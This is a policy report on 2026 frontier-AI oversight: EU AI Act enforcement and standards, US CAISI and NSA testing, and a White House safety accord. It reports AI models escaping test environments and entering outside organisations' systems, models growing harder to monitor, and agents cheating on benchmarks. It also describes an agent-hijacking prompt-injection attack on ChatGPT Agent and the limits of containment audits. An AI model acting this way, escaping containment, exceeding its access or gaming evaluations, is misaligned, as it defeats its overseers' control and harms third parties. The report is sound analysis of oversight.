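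A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that such companies must demonstrate compliance by other means, while signatories benefit from "increased trust" from the Commission and others because they are open about their measures. That trust is warranted only if someone checks the measures. xAI signed only some of the code's chapters, which at least shows that it read them closely enough to reject others.

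The AI Office also chairs a taskforce in which signatories meet to apply the code consistently, according to a Commission description quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists four main powers: to demand documents, to evaluate a model and obtain access to it, to order corrective measures, and to impose fines. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

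The Commission seems to have far too few people for a job of this size. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The Commission has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know things that even a well-staffed unit could not learn from documents.

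Its first test came almost immediately, over an incident in July in which two OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, though Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they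 gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Companies are legally required to answer these requests. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for failing to respond.

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, although both had signed the code in full. It asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

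The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market, and a model still in testing may not be on any market. If the Act does not cover such models, the EU could have little power over them, even when they are more capable than the widely used chatbots it can regulate.

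By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In the same month three advocacy groups, with support from Stuart Russell and others, urged EU leaders to use the full range of sanctions. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the means to verify claims such as evaluation results and the computing power used in training.

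These steps, which came within four months of the start of enforcement, are still only questions, but companies must answer them. No government could compel answers under the White House or Seoul pledges.

### Harmonised standards and their missed deadlines

The Commission has not asked anyone to write a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Its requests so far concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or serves as a safety component of a machine. These requests are still relevant because the same organisations would probably write a standard for frontier models, using the same procedure.

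Those organisations are CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write standards for AI.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. The committee missed that date. The Commission then updated its request and moved the deadline to August 2025, and the committee missed that too.

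In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together. The European Commission described this review in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. It also explained that the committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard, because the international standard and the AI Act define risk in fundamentally different ways. ISO usually defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to other people. A frontier developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management requirements.

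The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI, citing the late standards as one reason. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus did not postpone the main duties of frontier developers, for which the code of practice was ready.

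One weakness of relying on voluntary standards to fill in the details of a law is that companies on the standards committee gain time without legal duties if the work runs late, even if none of them tries to delay it.

The first AI standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286:2026, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on October 19, 2026, almost three and a half years after the original request. The other standards were still in development that month. By comparison, the code of practice took just over nine months from the first plenary to the final text.

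The Commission has since proposed reforms to speed up the whole European standards system and give smaller companies more say in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts on JTC 21. Their code of conduct forbids participants who use what they learned there to reveal other participants' identities or employers without those people's consent. On the committee's internal platform, even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed each expert.

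In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers tried to reconstruct the membership from outside. They searched for people who said online that they took part in JTC 21, often on LinkedIn, and found 143. They also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. The identified members fell into these groups:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
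| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The Observatory adds the first two groups and reports that 55% of the members represent corporate interests. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members, while most European companies had only one.

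The count is the best public evidence on the subject, but it covers only people who advertise their membership. Doing so helps consultants find clients, while civil servants may have no such incentive, so the sample could overstate industry's share of the membership.

The Commission has given two different accounts of the balance of participants. In January 2025 it acknowledged to the Observatory that industry still represented the majority. It later told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire that a committee task group launched in March 2025. The Commission says it holds no official statistics, and it gave neither a response rate nor a breakdown.

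Much may depend on how consultants describe themselves. If the Observatory's 24 consultants had ticked "independent", its own data would have shown

(143 − 54) / 143 = 89 / 143 ≈ 62%

outside industry instead of 45%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so nobody outside can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Headcounts also don't show differences in influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One expert told the Observatory of seeing people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, voice similar opinions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafting often starts from an empty page, so companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as the first text. A company has less to change if the final standard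 stays close to its policy.

### Expertise and safeguards

The Commission argues in its defence that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes highly technical people, and that private companies are the main users of the result. This is convincing for questions such as how to log a system's errors, where a company's engineers will know how to make a method workable, but less convincing for value judgements such as how much bias in hiring software is acceptable. JTC 21 must address both, since the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

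Several checks limit what industry can do. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, and the Commission assesses the finished standard before giving it legal effect. The European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can also write "common specifications", though it told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to do so.

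Consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses each have an EU-funded organisation to represent them. Two of these organisations hold influential positions. Small Business Standards leads the working group that hosts the standards on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. But the confederation's annual operating grant averages €366,000 and must cover all its standards work, including subjects unrelated to AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that most experts considered the barriers to civil society participation prohibitive, including the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry.

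Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that draft standards and minutes are not yet law, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful, but she encouraged it to press those bodies to be more open.

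A list of a committee's members and their clients would help reviewers find what the committee left out of a standard, such as a strict test that several companies opposed. Reviewers can reject a bad standard without knowing who wrote it, but omissions are harder to notice. Disclosure will matter more for general-purpose models, because fewer people outside the leading companies have worked on them. The Commission has not yet written its request for a standard on these models, so it can still make disclosure one of the terms.

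## US government testing of models before release

The US government also examines frontier models, but by agreement with their developers. Since 2024, a centre inside NIST has tested models from leading American companies, in some cases before release. In June 2026, President Trump added a second arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main electronic intelligence service, now uses secret tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to need early attention. Developers can legally decline to take part in either arrangement, though that may be unwise if they want to sell to the government.

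### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST after its 2023 executive order on AI. The institute reached its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), the companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

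The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name and emphasis. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, but he promised that the centre would still make sure AI systems were secure.

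On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had done most of its published work by then.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the renamed centre's work, including voluntary agreements with developers and "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre must also guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and help to ensure US dominance of international standards. So the office that looks for faults in American models also promotes the industry that makes them. This gives it a reason to be quiet about embarrassing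 results, though it doesn't make its tests wrong.

### What the agreements provide

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its new instructions. This brought the number of companies with agreements to five. Amazon and Meta appear in neither this announcement nor the earlier one, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

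NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which CAISI evaluates models before and after release and does research with the developers. Companies frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because when a model refuses to write an attack, testers can't tell whether it could have. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still unreleased models.

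NIST did not mention any power to delay a release or any duty to publish the testers' findings. It described the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story carried by ARY News, reported that a government page with details of the three new agreements had been removed. The link first returned an error and later led to CAISI's home page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

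### An attack on ChatGPT Agent

The best-documented test of an American product is CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after OpenAI released it in July 2025.

CAISI's testers found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, using the agent itself to help find them. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because the product's other protections blocked them. The testers then combined them with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection that gives an agent hidden instructions. The combined attack got past OpenAI's defences about half the time.

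An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on other websites. For example, if the user had asked the agent to compare hotel prices while logged in to an email account, the attacker could have sent messages in the user's name. CAISI reported the attack, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI published its own account in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

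This is good evidence that government testers can make a product safer. OpenAI has a large security staff and a strong interest in finding such flaws first, yet outsiders found flaws it had missed. But the successful attack was on a product people were already using, so early access didn't keep the flaws from reaching the public. OpenAI also chose which collaboration to describe, and the public can't tell how many of the other evaluations led to fixes or whether a company ever ignored a warning.

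The company also described a longer project with the UK's AI Security Institute, which began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes and let them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. The testers met with OpenAI about once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round, and by the end, jailbreaking the whole system required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. Testing of this sort takes months, longer than a government has if it promises to examine a model in 30 days.

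### What CAISI publishes

In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since CAISI replaced the US institute, the models named in NIST's list of CAISI news have been Chinese: several from DeepSeek, two from Z.ai, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. CAISI has used American models mostly for comparison.

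Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to let anyone download its weights by July 27. CAISI and the UK AISI published their test results on July 23, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They first used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test covers 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses.

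The second test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step route through them. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. These were the results, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt for the two Chinese models:

| | Average step reached, out of 32 | Attempts that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
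| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that could finish the course 30% of the time would still succeed at most once in about 15% of ten-attempt trials. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. CAISI acknowledged these limits and concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access.

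CAISI also combines results into a single score, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. Kimi K3's score is less certain than the other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison covers only what the models are able to do. Ordinary customers use the US models with safeguards on, and might still get more help with hacking from Kimi K3, the weaker Chinese model.

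CAISI could publish all this without including a working exploit, and it could presumably do the same for American models. But it learned about those models under agreements with their developers, who could stop cooperating. It needs no permission to test a model that anyone can use. The public therefore learns more about models CAISI tested without their developers' help than about those it tested under agreements.

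CAISI may also have been ordered to publish less. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials, citing reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings and asking them to let it continue where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help outside researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese systems. The Kimi K3 report came out four weeks after the letter, so CAISI didn't stop publishing altogether. It may have stopped publishing about American models, but that would be hard to tell from outside because it was already publishing little about them.

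### Standards for testing and for agents

CAISI's standards work is more open. Much of it concerns how to run an evaluation so that other people can trust the number at the end:

- *NIST AI 800-2*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, sets out preliminary good practice for automated tests of language models and agents, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains.
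- *NIST AI 800-3* covers statistics. CAISI argues there that evaluators should adopt an explicit model for analysing their results.
- *NIST AI 800-4* deals with monitoring after release. For that report NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of research, and recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.
- A draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

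If a model solves 30 of 41 hacking tasks, its score on those tasks is 73%. But a government wants to know how the model would do on tasks it hasn't seen, and 41 examples leave a lot of uncertainty about that. Two laboratories could report the same 73% with very different margins of error because one was describing performance on those 41 tasks and the other was estimating performance on new ones.

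Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they can act in ways the tester didn't foresee. An agent that finds a published answer online may get the same score as one that works out the attack itself, and CAISI's researchers have written about this kind of cheating. CAISI also has an initiative on agent standards, which aims to ensure that people can adopt agents with confidence, that agents act securely for their users, and that agents from different companies work together. The consultation on agent security that the Frontier Model Forum responded to is part of the same work.

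NIST's work on AI incidents is newer. *AI Incident Management*, a workshop presentation from May 2026 (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), traces this work to the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for existing emergency response plans to cover AI. After the Hugging Face attack in July showed the need for such guidance, the renamed centre published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

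These documents should help a company measure a danger properly. As with NIST's risk framework, the company still decides how much danger to accept.

### Executive Order 14409

The second arrangement grew out of alarm about Mythos, the Anthropic model whose first version the company withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in early May that White House officials had met technology companies and trade groups to discuss it. Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) then described a forthcoming order with voluntary testing before release and a role for the NSA. The White House delayed that order. Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk* attributed the delay to policy concerns and reported that the draft had proposed a voluntary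 90-day review.

On June 2, Trump signed a version with a shorter period, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which contains the testing scheme, gave the Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things, in consultation with NIST and others.

The first was to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA and several White House officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may never see the assessment of its own model.

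Their second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

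The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which some press accounts have confused with the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to several banks and power companies on October 31 and to everyone else on December 1, government access could start on October 1. If the period were counted back from the public release, it would start in November, when the partners already had the model. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would also meet its terms.

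Trump specified that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore gives the government no power to stop a model's release, even if it concludes that the model is extremely dangerous.

The order adds to CAISI's work without replacing it:

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | CAISI, within NIST | NSA, with CISA and the Treasury |
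| Main risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Public information | Some methods and results, mostly for Chinese models | The text of the order |
| Power to block a release | None announced | None |

Unlike California's computing threshold, a threshold based on ability would cover a small model that is very good at hacking. But the NSA measures only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would never become a covered frontier model.

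### What became of the framework

The White House's framework for testing AI models was due on August 1. On August 3, a White House official said it had been finished on time but would not describe its contents or name anyone who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over the framework with companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would show it only to those taking part. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

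Nobody has published a list of participants. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended the August 4 meeting, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) adds Google but notes that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, an article on the AI Now Institute's website, lists the same six large companies as taking part. However, attending a meeting about the framework is weak evidence of joining it, and none of these accounts shows that a company has submitted a model under it.

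In late August, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He would not say which companies NSA was talking to or whether any had given it an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) concluded that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operating.

All the models that the government is known to have handled early came before the framework. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market, and worked with the company on their security before allowing them back. It worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Forlini suggests that the framework was probably meant to formalize dealings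 like these.

The White House has also told developers that the programme will not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is a strange gap, because a developer can restrict a dangerous model on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have copied. The best defence of the exclusion is that the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and their makers would be unlikely to show them to NSA before release. NSA can also download any such model as soon as it comes out, although by then everyone else can too.

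### One agency and a secret standard

Mingyan Liu makes two objections to the order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). First, the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Second, the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether a company deserves to be one.

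The first objection needs a small qualification, because the Treasury and CISA share the job of developing the benchmarks, and the NSA director must consult other officials before designating a model. But being consulted does not give those officials a veto, and everyone involved works for the same president.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Test questions that become public soon end up in training data, and then a high score may show only that the model has seen the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. The NSA's tests may well include software vulnerabilities that the software's makers don't know about, and publishing those would help criminals exploit them.

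These arguments justify secrecy for little beyond the questions, the answers and perhaps the exact pass mark. Examination boards keep their papers secret until the day of the exam, but they publish the syllabus, the rules for appeals and the share of candidates who pass. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of ability it measures, how many models it has examined and how many crossed the threshold. The Kimi K3 report already gives more detail than that about one model's hacking ability.

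The case for keeping the framework secret is weaker still. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't require secrecy for the framework, which is an agreement about access, confidentiality and the choice of partners. Secrecy also prevents companies outside the talks from preparing to meet the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

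Liu proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Adding these assessors would probably improve the tests, since a second group of specialists could notice that a task was broken or a threshold was set too high or too low. It would do less to reassure people who distrust the government, because the Pentagon sponsors these centres and the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

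Liu's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would consult NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can find and repair its own weaknesses first, and a security company can build a product with it. Without criteria, a rejected hospital network cannot tell whether it lacked adequate safeguards or political connections. The government might reasonably keep the list of partners private, since it could help attackers choose targets, but publishing the requirements would help them very little.

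### What the public can learn from a secret test

If the NSA finds that a new model can break into water utilities, and the utilities get a month to repair their systems, their customers benefit even if they never hear of the test.

The test gives those customers little reason to trust the model, though, because they don't know which companies applied, what the test involved or how any of them performed.

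Publishing the designations alone wouldn't help much either. A "covered frontier model" is one that is very good at hacking, which doesn't make it unsafe to use. A model with excellent safeguards would carry the same label as one with hardly any. Customers need to know how well the safeguards work, which the order doesn't direct NSA to assess.

When a benchmark is classified, the public has to rely on the tester's reputation. NSA's technical reputation is very high, but in 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had published as a standard. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. Cryptographers had been able to raise suspicions years earlier because the standard was public, which they could not have done if it had been classified.

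The NSA also wants to use these models itself. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Such an agency may be an excellent judge of what a model can do, but it has a conflict of interest in deciding whether to make public a software weakness the model has found or keep it for its own use.

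### How voluntary is it?

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that companies cannot refuse the label, even though they can refuse to hand over a model. He also complained that NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order's text supports him, but the label has few consequences by itself because the order attaches no duties to it. NSA would also struggle to assess an unreleased model if the developer refused to share it.

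Pressure on companies is more likely to come from the government's role as a large customer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that companies were pitching safety ideas to keep their federal contracts, while lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to help evaluate models that federal offices might buy.

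Two disputes between the government and Anthropic in 2026 would probably make an AI executive more hesitant to refuse NSA testing. After Anthropic refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The government then imposed the export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. Neither dispute is known to have begun with a refusal to allow government testing, so they aren't evidence that the testing programme is compulsory.

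The government's need for advanced models gives the companies some protection. In a separate directive in June, the White House told defence and intelligence agencies to obtain the most advanced models without delay and to avoid depending on one supplier. When the export controls took effect, parts of NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, so the government's pressure also hurt the government itself. This gives a leading developer some bargaining power, but a smaller one whose model the Pentagon could easily do without is much less able to refuse.

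Trump's order rules out a licensing requirement but does not forbid agencies to consider participation in the programme when they award contracts. Such a ban would have made the programme more clearly voluntary.

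## The White House accord of 2026 and its external auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an agreement at the White House in which the companies promised to have an outside auditor check their safety controls. The agreement is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has fewer than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

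The accord's promise of external auditors goes further than the Seoul pledge of 2024, which did not require outside assessment. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They have not announced what the auditors will measure or who will see the results.

### Who signed, and what prompted it

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose other four members signed. Microsoft also holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

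Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. According to the reports Stan summarises, the idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch. A year earlier Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which would have required it to send its safety framework and model reports to a regulator. Under the accord, a company's auditors report to a committee of its own board.

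The accord followed a summer of incidents in which models reached outside systems during tests. Developers usually test how well a model can hack by letting it attack practice targets in a closed environment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from such an environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents, as did Google, according to AFP.

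These cases involved no criminal or careless customer. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to prevent such incidents, because the developer has asked the model to hack and needs it to try. The containment failed, and only the developer can inspect it.

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and other major developers backed the call, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. None of the accord's commitments would slow development. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

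### The four layers

Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control. Mascellino describes them as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
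2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

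A company might test a model's hacking skills on a closed network. Its engineers block every connection to the internet and install an alarm that goes off if the model tries to make one. The internal team tries to connect from inside the network and checks whether anyone responded to the alarm. The external auditor runs its own tests. If the alarm failed twice in November, the board committee should hear about it and ask what the engineers have changed.

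Large companies already look after their money this way. Governance Authority's *Internal Control* sets out the usual division of labour, in which managers design and run the controls, internal auditors evaluate them, and the board oversees the whole system. For instance, a company might require two signatures on any payment above $10,000 and have its internal auditors check a sample of these payments for the second signature. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires the managers of American public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

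The accord borrows the layers of financial auditing without the support that financial auditors have. Governance Authority's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* explains that auditors can measure a company's controls against recognised criteria, most often the COSO framework. A public board also inspects the audit firms, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

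Financial control is also supposed to give reasonable assurance, not certainty. A company can lose some money to a dishonest clerk and still have sound controls. The accord's promise about hacking is absolute, and an ordinary audit is poorly suited to testing it. Suppose a containment system fails once in every 1,000 escape attempts, and the company's models make 2,000 attempts in a year. An auditor who observes 100 attempts will see no failure with probability

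0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%,

but the probability that the system gets through the whole year without an escape is only

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14%.

The auditor would probably pass the system, and a model would probably escape. To catch a weakness like this, an auditor has to look for ways to break the containment instead of sampling its normal operation, and that takes different skills and much more access.

### How much the inner layers can do

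Some signatories already had parts of this structure, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI, for example, has had a board safety committee since 2024, but it did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before that attack. Company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, which never had adequate security checks.

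If that account is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger but had no way to make their superiors act. The accord could help because the internal auditors report to directors as well as to the executives who want the model released. A director who has received a written warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

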